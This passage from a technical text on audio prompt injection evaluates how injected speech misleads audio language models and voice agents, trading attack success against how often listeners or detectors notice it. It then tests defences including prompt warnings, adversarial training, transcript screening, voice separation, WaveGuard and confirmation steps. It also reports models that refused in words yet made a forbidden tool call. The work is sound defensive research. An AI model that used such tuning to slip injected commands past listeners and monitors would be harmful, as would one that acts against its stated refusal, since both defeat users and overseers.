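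Effect means the attack success rate minus the rate for the muted recording, or the drop in accuracy if a study reports nothing else. The measure of detectability should match how the audio is checked, such as the noticed rate for a human listener or target recall for a transcript check.

### Finding the frontier

One setting dominates another if it is at least as effective and no more detectable, and better on one of the two. The frontier consists of the settings that no other tested setting dominates. A reader can find it by sorting the settings from least to most detectable, putting the more effective one first if two are tied, and keeping each setting that is more effective than everything above it.

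For example, Chen and Ghadiyaram give both the noticed rate and the model's success at gains of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 2. Each increase in gain raised both figures, so all four gains are on the frontier. The frontier excludes only settings that are worse than another setting on one measure and no better on the other, so an attacker would still have to decide how much success to give up to be noticed less often.

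### Comparing at matched detectability

Four plays at gain 1 will probably mislead a model more than one play at gain 1, but listeners will probably notice them more too, so this comparison does little to show which setting is better. A fairer test is to lower the gain of the four plays until they are as hard to detect as the single play, and then compare success.

Research on altered images shows that comparing success and detectability together can change which attack looks stealthier. Researchers usually give every attack the same limit on how far each pixel may change. At the standard limit, a basic attack called PGD distorts images less than stronger attacks do, but it succeeds only about 32% of the time. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, varied the limit for each attack. The stronger attacks reached 32% success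 at much smaller limits, where they distorted the images less than PGD on the reported measures, so PGD had looked stealthier only because it was weaker. Dai and colleagues used automatic measures of image quality and say that tests with people are the natural next step.

Attacks given the same limits can also differ in audibility. When Makarov and colleagues attacked three speech-enhancement systems under identical limits, the signal-to-noise ratios were 12.88 and 12.90 dB for two of them but 7.90 dB for the third. The first two ratios are close enough that the success of those attacks can be compared directly. Their word error rates against the attacker's sentence were 20% and 23%, a small gap given how widely the results varied across the 100 recordings. On the third system the attack was louder and much less successful, with an error rate of 80%.

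The published data on injected speech provide only one side of a comparison at equal noticed rates. The noticed rate was 34.8% at gain 0.1 and 69.6% at gain 0.25. If it rises linearly with the level in decibels, it reaches 50% at a gain of about 0.15. The attack success rate there would be about 28%, ten points above the muted rate. To provide the other side, someone could test four plays at the gain where listeners notice them half the time and check whether the attack success rate is above or below 28%.

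### Showing uncertainty on both axes

Each point needs error bars for both success and detection, and for injected speech the detection bar is much wider. At gain 0.1, the 95% interval for the noticed rate runs from 19% to 55%, while the interval for the model's success, based on 1,385 questions, is about ±2.3 points. Adding listeners would therefore improve the plot much more than running the model on more questions.

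Two settings can differ even when their error bars overlap, especially if both used the same clips. A better check is to resample the data by drawing clips and listeners at random, with replacement, then recalculating every point and finding the frontier again. After a few thousand repeats, the tester can report how often each setting was on the frontier and how often one setting dominated another.

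The frontier also tends to overstate how well an attacker can do, because a setting can get onto it by luck. Choosing the frontier settings on half of the clips and measuring them again on the other half removes this bias.

### Why an average needs stated weights

Chen and Ghadiyaram also average five rescaled measures of detectability into one score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, describes weights as value judgements, and this includes equal weights. Three of the five measures, the shifts in spectral entropy, flatness and CLAP variance, have not been validated with listeners, yet together they get 60% of the weight. Target recall gets 20%. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well AI models use software tools for financial tasks, has a similar imbalance. Its overall score is a plain average of nine metrics, but six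 of them come from a language model's judgements, so those judgements make up 67% of the score.

The choice of weights can determine the result. Four plays had the largest flatness shift but the smallest CLAP shift. If each measure is rescaled so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1, four plays score 1 on flatness and 0 on CLAP, and their weighted average equals the weight given to flatness.

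That kind of rescaling also makes each score depend on which other settings were tested. RMS increases of 0.033 and 0.038 differ by 0.03 after the tested range, 0.004 to 0.158, is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 0.038 had been the largest increase tested, they would differ by 0.15.

Averaging overlapping measures also counts what they share twice. Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a leaderboard that averaged six benchmark scores for 4,576 language models in *BenchScope*. Two of the benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. When they drew 10,000 sets of random weights for the benchmarks, the top model changed in 38% of them.

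Other rankings are much more stable. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents at running an online shop, ranks models under three weightings, and the top four models and the last one keep their places in all three. A tester can check a ranking's stability in minutes by recalculating it with other weights, so there is little reason to assume it.

Defenders don't need weights if a reviewer looks at every clip that any of several checks flags. The combined detectability is then the share of clips that at least one check flags, which testers can count directly. A weak result on one check can't cancel a strong result on another.

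### Three settings on MMA-Bench

Chen and Ghadiyaram's results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMA-Bench include three settings that are useful to compare. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Setting | Average accuracy | RMS increase |
|---|---|---|
| Four plays at gain 1 | 51.2% | 0.033 |
| One play at gain 2 | 58.0% | 0.038 |
| One play at gain 8 | 52.9% | 0.158 |

Four plays at gain 1 dominate both other settings on these axes. Their advantage over gain 2 is in accuracy, since the two settings add nearly equal energy. Their advantage over gain 8 is in the RMS increase. The accuracy gap with gain 8 is only 1.7 points, and sampling error could produce a gap of about four points if the test used some 1,300 questions.

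Average accuracy weights audio and visual questions equally. Chen and Ghadiyaram report that raising the gain to 8 produced the strongest attack on visual questions, so accuracy on those must have fallen below the 60.1% for four plays. On visual questions alone, neither setting dominates the other. Four plays were the stronger attack on average because they reduced accuracy on audio questions further, to 42.2%. At gain 8, audio accuracy must have been above 45.7% for the average to reach 52.9%.

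Adding a listener axis could again change which settings dominate, because a setting would then have to be at least as good on all three axes. Nobody has published noticed rates for these three settings, but all three are loud enough that the rates would probably be close to 100% and make little difference to the comparison. The share of listeners who understand every word might matter more. It was 82.6% at gain 2, and four plays give people three more chances to catch a word they missed. If that raised the share to 95%, four plays would be more effective but easier to understand than one play at gain 2, and both settings would be on the frontier.

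At lower volumes, listeners could notice either a single louder play or several quieter ones more often. One play at gain 0.2 adds the same energy as four plays at gain 0.1. Interpolating between the published rates suggests that listeners would notice the single play about 61% of the time. If the published rate at gain 0.1 is for a single play, the rate for four plays could be anywhere from 35%, if the same people miss every copy, to 82%, if they miss each copy independently. The RMS increase would be the same for both settings in either case.

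Automatic measures can't replace the missing listener data. Liu and colleagues tested how well such measures separate noticeable changes to music from imperceptible ones. The best existing measure had an F1 score of 63.1%, where 100% means no misses and no false alarms.

Adding an axis can add settings to the frontier but can't remove any, except when settings tie exactly. With enough axes, almost every setting will be best at something. Testers should therefore choose the axes before they see the results, based on who is likely to be listening.

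### Estimating unnoticed success

For risk assessment, a tester may want one number that combines the two axes. A natural choice is the share of questions on which the speech changes the model's answer to the attacker's and a listener fails to notice the voice. A rough estimate is

unnoticed success ≈ (attack success rate − muted rate) × (1 − noticed rate)

This is also a composite, but its result is a percentage of questions, whereas an average of rescaled measures has no such meaning. With Chen and Ghadiyaram's data, it gives:

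| Gain | Rise in attack success (points) | Ratings that missed the voice | Estimated unnoticed success (points) | Range from the listener interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 77.3% | 2.8 | 2.0–3.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 65.2% | 4.4 | 3.1–5.5 |
| 0.25 | 14.0 | 30.4% | 4.3 | 2.2–7.1 |
| 2 | 36.4 | 0% | 0 | 0–5.2 |

The estimated unnoticed effect is small at both very low and very high gains, because very quiet speech rarely changes the answer and nearly everyone hears very loud speech. A tester who checked only gains of 0.05 and 2 would put the greatest unnoticed effect at 2.8 points and miss the higher values in between. Interpolation suggests a peak of about 5 points near a gain of 0.15, but nobody has tested that gain.

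The peak also depends on how many people listen. If five people listen and each might notice the attack independently, it stays hidden only when all five miss it. The estimates then fall to 1.0 point at gain 0.05, 0.8 at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.25, so the quietest of the four settings becomes the most dangerous.

These figures are too uncertain to rank the middle gains, because the listener samples are small and the ranges in the table overlap heavily. Even at gain 2, where the figure is zero, the true rate of unnoticed success could be several percentage points, although few people are likely to miss a voice that loud. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about how often the attack succeeds on the model, which matters most at gain 0.05.

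Multiplying the two averages assumes that the model's success and the listener's failure to notice are independent across clips. They probably aren't, because a quiet soundtrack makes the voice clearer to both. Suppose that at gain 0.25 half the clips are quiet, with a 24-point rise in success and a 95% noticed rate, and the other half are noisy, with a 4-point rise and a 44% noticed rate. The overall averages match the published ones, but unnoticed success is only 1.7 points instead of 4.3. In principle, unnoticed success could be anywhere from 0 to 14 points given the published averages at this gain.

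The listening study and the model's test also used different videos. If the soundtracks in the model's test masked the voice better, people might have noticed speech at gain 0.25 in those videos only as often as they noticed it at gain 0.1 in the listening study. The estimate for gain 0.25 would then be 9.1 points.

The calculation makes no correction for false alarms, because Chen and Ghadiyaram's written results don't give a rate. If false alarms are guesses, which occur equally often when a listener misses a real voice, the correction is

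corrected unnoticed success = unnoticed success / (1 − false-alarm rate)

With the 6% false-alarm rate from Qin and colleagues' second round, the estimates for the three quieter gains become 3.0, 4.7 and 4.5 points. With the 18% rate from Ettenhofer and colleagues, they become 3.4, 5.4 and 5.2. Applying one rate to every gain raises all the estimates by the same proportion, so it can't change which gain looks worst. The correction is appropriate for estimating whether people heard the voice, but not whether a moderator would flag the clip, because a moderator can also flag it by a lucky guess.

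### Measuring unnoticed success directly

Giving the same files to the model and to listeners would solve most of these problems. Two studies of optimised perturbations did part of this. Yakura and Sakuma played listeners the six clips that had fooled their speech recogniser, and the listening test in *Dompteur* also used clips from successful attacks. Such tests show how often people notice successful attacks, but without failed attacks for comparison, they can't show whether people notice successful ones more or less often.

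A full experiment would start with several hundred short clips, each with a question, a fixed wrong answer as the target, and one recording of the injected phrase. The tester would save a muted version of each clip and one version for every setting, then run all of them through the model several times. Listeners would hear the same saved files under the protocol for single clips. For each setting, the result is

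unnoticed success = average over clips of (rise in attack success on that clip × share of its listeners who missed the voice)

The two rates can be multiplied within a clip because the model and the listener respond to the same file separately. Averaging these products across clips then accounts for any tendency for people to notice the clips that mislead the model. The difference between this average and the product of the two overall averages is the covariance, which shows how far the rough estimate was off.

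Each clip needs only one listener per setting, because errors in ratings tend to cancel over many clips. If around 5% of attacks succeed unnoticed, about 500 clips would be enough to estimate that rate to within roughly two percentage points. Having 50 people rate the same ten clips would require as many ratings but show far less about how clips differ.

### Reporting checklist

A report that compares settings should include:

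- The gain, speech level, number of plays and start time of every tested setting, including those off the frontier.
- The axes, the listener or automatic check each one represents, and whether the tester chose them before seeing the results.
- The muted rate and the attack success rate, with counts and intervals.
- The noticed rate, understood rate and false-alarm rate, also with counts and intervals.
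- At least one comparison at matched detectability, with the method of interpolation if there was any.
- Every detectability measure separately. Any composite needs its formula, scaling and weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed test for robot-control systems, recommends trying at least three sets of weights and flagging every change in the ranking.
- Whether the model and the listeners received the same files. If they didn't, the report should label unnoticed success as an estimate.
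- The results for each clip, so that others can recalculate the frontier.

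## Testing defences across volume, repetition and timing

A defence can make the model less responsive to injected speech, make the speech easier to detect, or limit what a misled model can do. Researchers have tested each kind of defence, but mostly without varying volume, repetition and timing separately. An attacker who controls all three can look for a combination that the defence handles badly.

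### Designing the test

The basic test runs the same files through the system with the defence on and off. The files should cover a grid of settings, such as five gains, three repetition patterns (one play, four plays and continuous speech) and three start times. Continuous speech has no start time to vary, so this grid has 5 × (3 + 3 + 1) = 35 settings, plus the muted recording. For a defence that changes the model's answers, the benefit at each setting is

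benefit = rise in attack success without the defence − rise with the defence

Each rise is measured from the clean rate of the same version of the system. The important figure for a detector is the share of attacked clips on which the model gives the attacker's answer and the detector raises no alarm. Testers have to check both outcomes on each clip, because a detector may mostly catch attacks that would have failed anyway.

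The report should give the result at the attacker's best setting as well as the average, because a defence that halves the average success rate could have no effect at that setting.

The clean recordings should include questions that can only be answered from the speech. Otherwise a defence that made the model ignore all speech would look excellent, just as a model that recognises speech poorly can look robust. The results should include accuracy, false alarms and completed tasks on clean recordings.

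### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt. Chen and Ghadiyaram told Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to treat spoken or written directions about how to answer as untrusted content. On WorldSense, this instruction lowered the attack success rate only from 60.57% to 58.80%. Under attack, it corrected 28 answers and spoiled 14 that had been right, an improvement barely larger than chance would produce. On clean recordings, it corrected 37 answers and spoiled 28, so there was no sign that it reduced accuracy.

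The reminder may have warned about the wrong thing, because it mentions directions, while the injected speech in this test only states an answer. In a separate test on MMA-Bench's audio questions, a warning that mentioned injected speech turned 16 wrong answers into right ones and three right answers into wrong ones. That test used a fine-tuned model and different questions, so it doesn't show that the wording made the difference.

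Hou and colleagues tried defensive system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Higher numbers are better in this table, and each cell gives the result without and then with the prompt:

| Model | Background sounds (attacks withstood) | Competing question (attacks withstood) | Stereotyped remark (score) | Emotion rating (index) | Sound-quality rating (index) |
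|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 26% → 28% | 3% → 5% | 0.99 → 0.99 | – | 0.33 → 0.46 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 32% → 30% | 92% → 98% | 0.43 → 0.62 | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.04 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% → 15% | 10% → 32% | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.31 → 0.42 |
| SALMONN | 64% → 68% | 48% → 75% | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 19% → 21% | 94% → 96% | 0.83 → 0.85 | 0.29 → 0.42 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

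The prompts made SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio much more robust when a spoken question competed with the typed one, but GPT-4o-audio still failed 95% of the time. Qwen-Omni-Turbo became slightly less robust in two scenarios and clearly more robust in the other three.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because Hou and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each kind of attack. A deployed assistant would need one prompt for all of them. The prompts could also harm ordinary use, which the comparison doesn't measure. One is an instruction to disregard sounds such as wind and running water, which would be unhelpful if the user wanted to know what was making a noise.

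### Training on attacked clips

Chen and Ghadiyaram also fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 998 ten-second videos from AudioSet. They added a voice naming the wrong sound to the videos and trained the model to give the original label anyway. They trained a second copy on the same videos without the voice, to show how much extra training helps by itself.

| Version | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success rate |
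|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.71% | 24.10% | 60.57% |
| Original with the reminder | 49.27% | 24.98% | 58.80% |
| Trained on clean clips | 49.78% | 25.43% | 58.30% |
| Trained on attacked clips | 48.58% | 28.08% | 51.99% |

Training on attacked clips lowered the attack success rate by 8.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for training on clean clips. This advantage held with two more random seeds. Over the three runs, the model trained on attacked clips was about 0.9 points less accurate on clean videos than the one trained on clean clips. WorldSense videos contain a lot of speech, so such a small loss suggests that the model hadn't simply learned to ignore voices.

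The model trained on attacked clips avoided the attacker's answer on 107 questions where the model trained on clean clips gave it. It answered 59 of these correctly and gave a different wrong answer to the other 48. The injected speech also still had some influence on its internal scores. At layer 25, the model favoured the attacker's option over the other wrong ones on 99 of 113 questions, compared with 105 for the original model.

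The training attack differed from the test attack in volume, repetition, voice and wording. In training, the voice spoke one phrase once, starting one second into the clip, at the same RMS as the soundtrack. The test attack on WorldSense used another voice and script, at gain 2, and repeated the phrase until the end of the clip. Some protection carried over to this unfamiliar attack, but the result doesn't show which of these differences kept it so small.

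Testers could check whether a defence works beyond its training setting by starting from that setting and changing one thing at a time. They would play the training phrase once at increasing volumes, then repeat it more times at the original volume, then try later start times. If protection disappeared with more repetitions, the next round of training should include repeated phrases. Testers should keep some combinations of volume, repetition and timing out of the training set, so that the final test can show whether protection extends to settings not used in training.

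### Screening a transcript

A transcript screener transcribes the soundtrack with a speech recogniser, then checks the text for signs of an attack using a list of phrases or a language model. It works with any audio model and gives a human reviewer a transcript to read.

The screener can't flag words that are missing from the transcript. Whisper found only about half of the target words at gain 0.5, while speech at gain 0.05 still changed some of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers. But low recall doesn't by itself show how many successful attacks the screener would miss, because a soundtrack that masks a faint voice for the recogniser may also mask it for the model.

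Even with a perfect transcript, the screener must decide whether a sentence belongs in the video. A voice announcing the answer to a question stands out, except perhaps in a quiz show, but a voice that says an animal is a horse could be ordinary narration. Repetition should make screening easier, but songs and language lessons also repeat phrases, so the clean test set needs some of each. To cover timing, the test should place the same phrase under dialogue and in a pause.

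### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues built a defence for voice agents that checks the audio before the agent acts on it, without needing a stored sample of the user's voice.

1. A neural network splits the recording into two tracks, one for the dominant speaker, whom the defence takes to be the user, and one for whatever else might be speech. If the second track is almost silent, the recording passes.
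2. Another network summarises the voice on each track as a list of numbers, and the defence measures how similar the lists are. Low similarity suggests two different people. The cut-off depends on the strength of the second track, because a faint voice is harder to identify.
3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second track. Laughter, interjections and very short fragments pass.

The defence blocks the input only if the second track is strong enough, seems to come from another speaker and contains meaningful speech. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, it reduced attack success more than two prompt-based defences did. Averaging the results for the ten attack methods within each class gives these rates across the eleven agents:

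| Attack class | Success without defence | Success with defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible, such as commands on ultrasound | 76.1% | 18.1% | 76% |
| Distorted or whispered speech | 34.2% | 7.0% | 80% |
| Foreign language, dialect or altered speed | 57.0% | 22.7% | 60% |

The last class, which is the closest to ordinary injected speech, had the smallest relative reduction. Results also varied widely around the average within a class. Success for one inaudible method fell from 70.55% to 2.32%, but for another it fell only from 81.55% to 33.95%.

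Liu and colleagues break these results down by attack method, but not by volume, number of plays or overlap. A very faint voice might fail the strength check and so get past the defence. Longer or repeated speech should give the speaker comparison more audio to compare. Heavy overlap could leave traces of each voice on the other's track, which would make two people seem more alike. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is also less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's own voice.

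The false alarm rate depends heavily on where the user is. Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions with background noise from six places and ran 200 trials for each. The rate was at most 1.5% with noise from a station, a street, a bus or a park, but rose to 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. The defence works by detecting a second person saying something meaningful, which is common in meetings. Most videos also contain such speech, so the method would be a poor way to screen uploads.

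False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 in the cafeteria came from an attacker, the defence would raise about 140 false alarms for every attack. Even the station result, with no false alarms in 200 trials, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, or 19 false alarms per attack. Testing a defence for everyday use requires thousands of clean recordings from the places where people will use the device.

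### Forcing hidden sounds into the open

An older defence, *Dompteur* (2021), is designed to make attacks audible, on the assumption that some will succeed. It was built to counter optimised perturbations, which can be hidden in parts of a recording that people don't perceive. It uses a model of human hearing to delete those parts, including faint sounds that louder ones mask. It also discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech.

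The researchers retrained a speech recogniser, Kaldi, on the filtered audio. Its word error rate on clean speech was 6.10% with the standard filter, compared with 5.90% for the original system. The stricter filters they recommend raised the error rate by at least 1.8 percentage points.

An attacker who knew about the defence still succeeded on all 50 test recordings with the standard filter, but on only two of 50 with a strict one. The paper's main result is that the attacker had to add 24.33 dB more noise than in attacks designed to be inaudible to the original system, but this is an average of the two successes against the strict filter. With the standard filter, the difference was about 5 dB.

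In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100. For each recording they heard the original, a deliberately noisy version, an attack on ordinary Kaldi and attacks on the defence at three strengths. Which version they heard explained about 77% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers conclude that the defence made attacks clearly noticeable. The 77% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it includes the clean original and the deliberately noisy version, whose ratings would differ greatly whatever the defence did. But the conclusion is plausible for the strict filter, where the added noise was stronger than the original sound.

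The filter can't do much about plainly audible injected speech, because it keeps what people can hear and the frequencies that carry speech. It might remove parts of a very faint voice masked by the soundtrack, which would push an attacker towards louder settings. At gain 2, where listeners in the study reported a voice in every rating, the words would probably pass through almost intact. Making an attack audible also doesn't help if the recording goes straight to an automated moderator without anyone listening to it.

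### Attackers who know the defence

WaveGuard, the defence by Hussain and colleagues, shows how misleading a test can be when the attacker doesn't know about the defence. WaveGuard makes a slightly altered copy of each recording and compares the transcripts of the two. Optimised perturbations are often fragile, so the alteration tends to change the transcript of an attacked recording much more than that of a clean one. Hussain and colleagues tried five alterations, first on existing attacks and then on attacks by someone with full knowledge of the defence:

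| Alteration | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate, then restore it | 100% | 50% |
| Round the sample values | 98.5% | 50% |
| Weaken high and low frequencies | 99.5% | 50% |
| Rebuild the sound from a compressed spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% |
| Rebuild the sound from a model of the vocal tract | 100% | 86.0% |

All five alterations looked nearly perfect in the first test, but three fell to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, against an attacker who had prepared for them. The other two also fell to 50% when Hussain and colleagues allowed much stronger perturbations. Those perturbations had peaks roughly 30 dB higher than an attack on an undefended recogniser needed, so the defence still made the attack much easier to notice.

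WaveGuard would probably miss injected speech because clearly spoken words survive a mild alteration, so they should appear in the transcripts of both the original and the altered audio. An attacker who knows about the defence can try different volumes, repetition patterns and start times and keep whatever works best. Testing the whole grid imitates that search. As with the frontier, testers should measure the best setting again on clips they didn't use to choose it.

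*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) introduces AudioHijack, an attack that uses optimised perturbations, and tests similar defences against it on audio language models. Adding examples of attacked and ordinary requests to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven points for most of the attacker's goals. A version of WaveGuard that compares the model's output scores instead of transcripts had an AUC below 0.6 for every alteration tested. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

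A detector based on unusual patterns of attention inside the model did much better, catching 93% of attacks. When the attacker knew about the detector, it caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten points. The detector requires access to the model's internals, and nobody has shown that ordinary speech produces the same pattern.

The paper also tested having the model check its own reply against the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean inputs. It almost never caught replies in which the model refused the request or denied hearing any audio. Injected speech that changes a factual answer could be just as hard to catch this way. If the user asks which animal is in a video, "horse" fits the request even when the animal is a cat.

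### Confirming consequential actions

An agent that can send messages, spend money or unlock doors can ask the user first, which limits the damage even if injected speech has already misled the model. One result from the AudioHijack tests suggests that asking can help. Attacks designed to make models read a calendar and email its contents succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked for confirmation before sending the email. The experiment didn't include users who might have said yes.

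Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user when their detector raises an alarm, but note that the extra step has a drawback. At the false-alarm rate they found in the meeting room, the agent would interrupt about one in three ordinary requests. People interrupted that often may start approving actions without thinking. Asking only before consequential actions would reduce the number of questions and still protect the user when the detector misses an attack.

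The agent must also determine whose approval counts. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of attacks on audio agents, separates identifying a speaker from deciding what that speaker may control. A guest may be speaking to the device in a genuine voice, but that doesn't entitle them to open the owner's safe. The survey says a security failure occurs when the system permits an action that its rules would forbid if it had correctly identified the speaker and whom they were addressing.

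*MSI-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants that serve several people. In one scenario, a person requests an action that needs a second person's approval. The assistant should do only what the second person has approved, refuse if they said no, and check with them if they haven't decided. Testers could adapt these cases to injected speech by making the unauthorised request quieter, repeating it, or playing it while the second person is talking.

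A spoken "yes" is weak confirmation because it may come from the same loudspeaker as the command. A tap on a screen that shows the exact action and recipient is safer because speech can't produce a tap, whatever its volume, repetition or timing. The software should hold the action until the tap arrives rather than rely on the model to wait. The survey cites cases in which a model refused a harmful request in words but still made the forbidden tool call. A test should therefore count how many actions the system carried out, how many of those the user had approved, and how often the system interrupted ordinary requests. Confirmation doesn't protect a moderation system or a video summary, because the harm there is the wrong answer itself.
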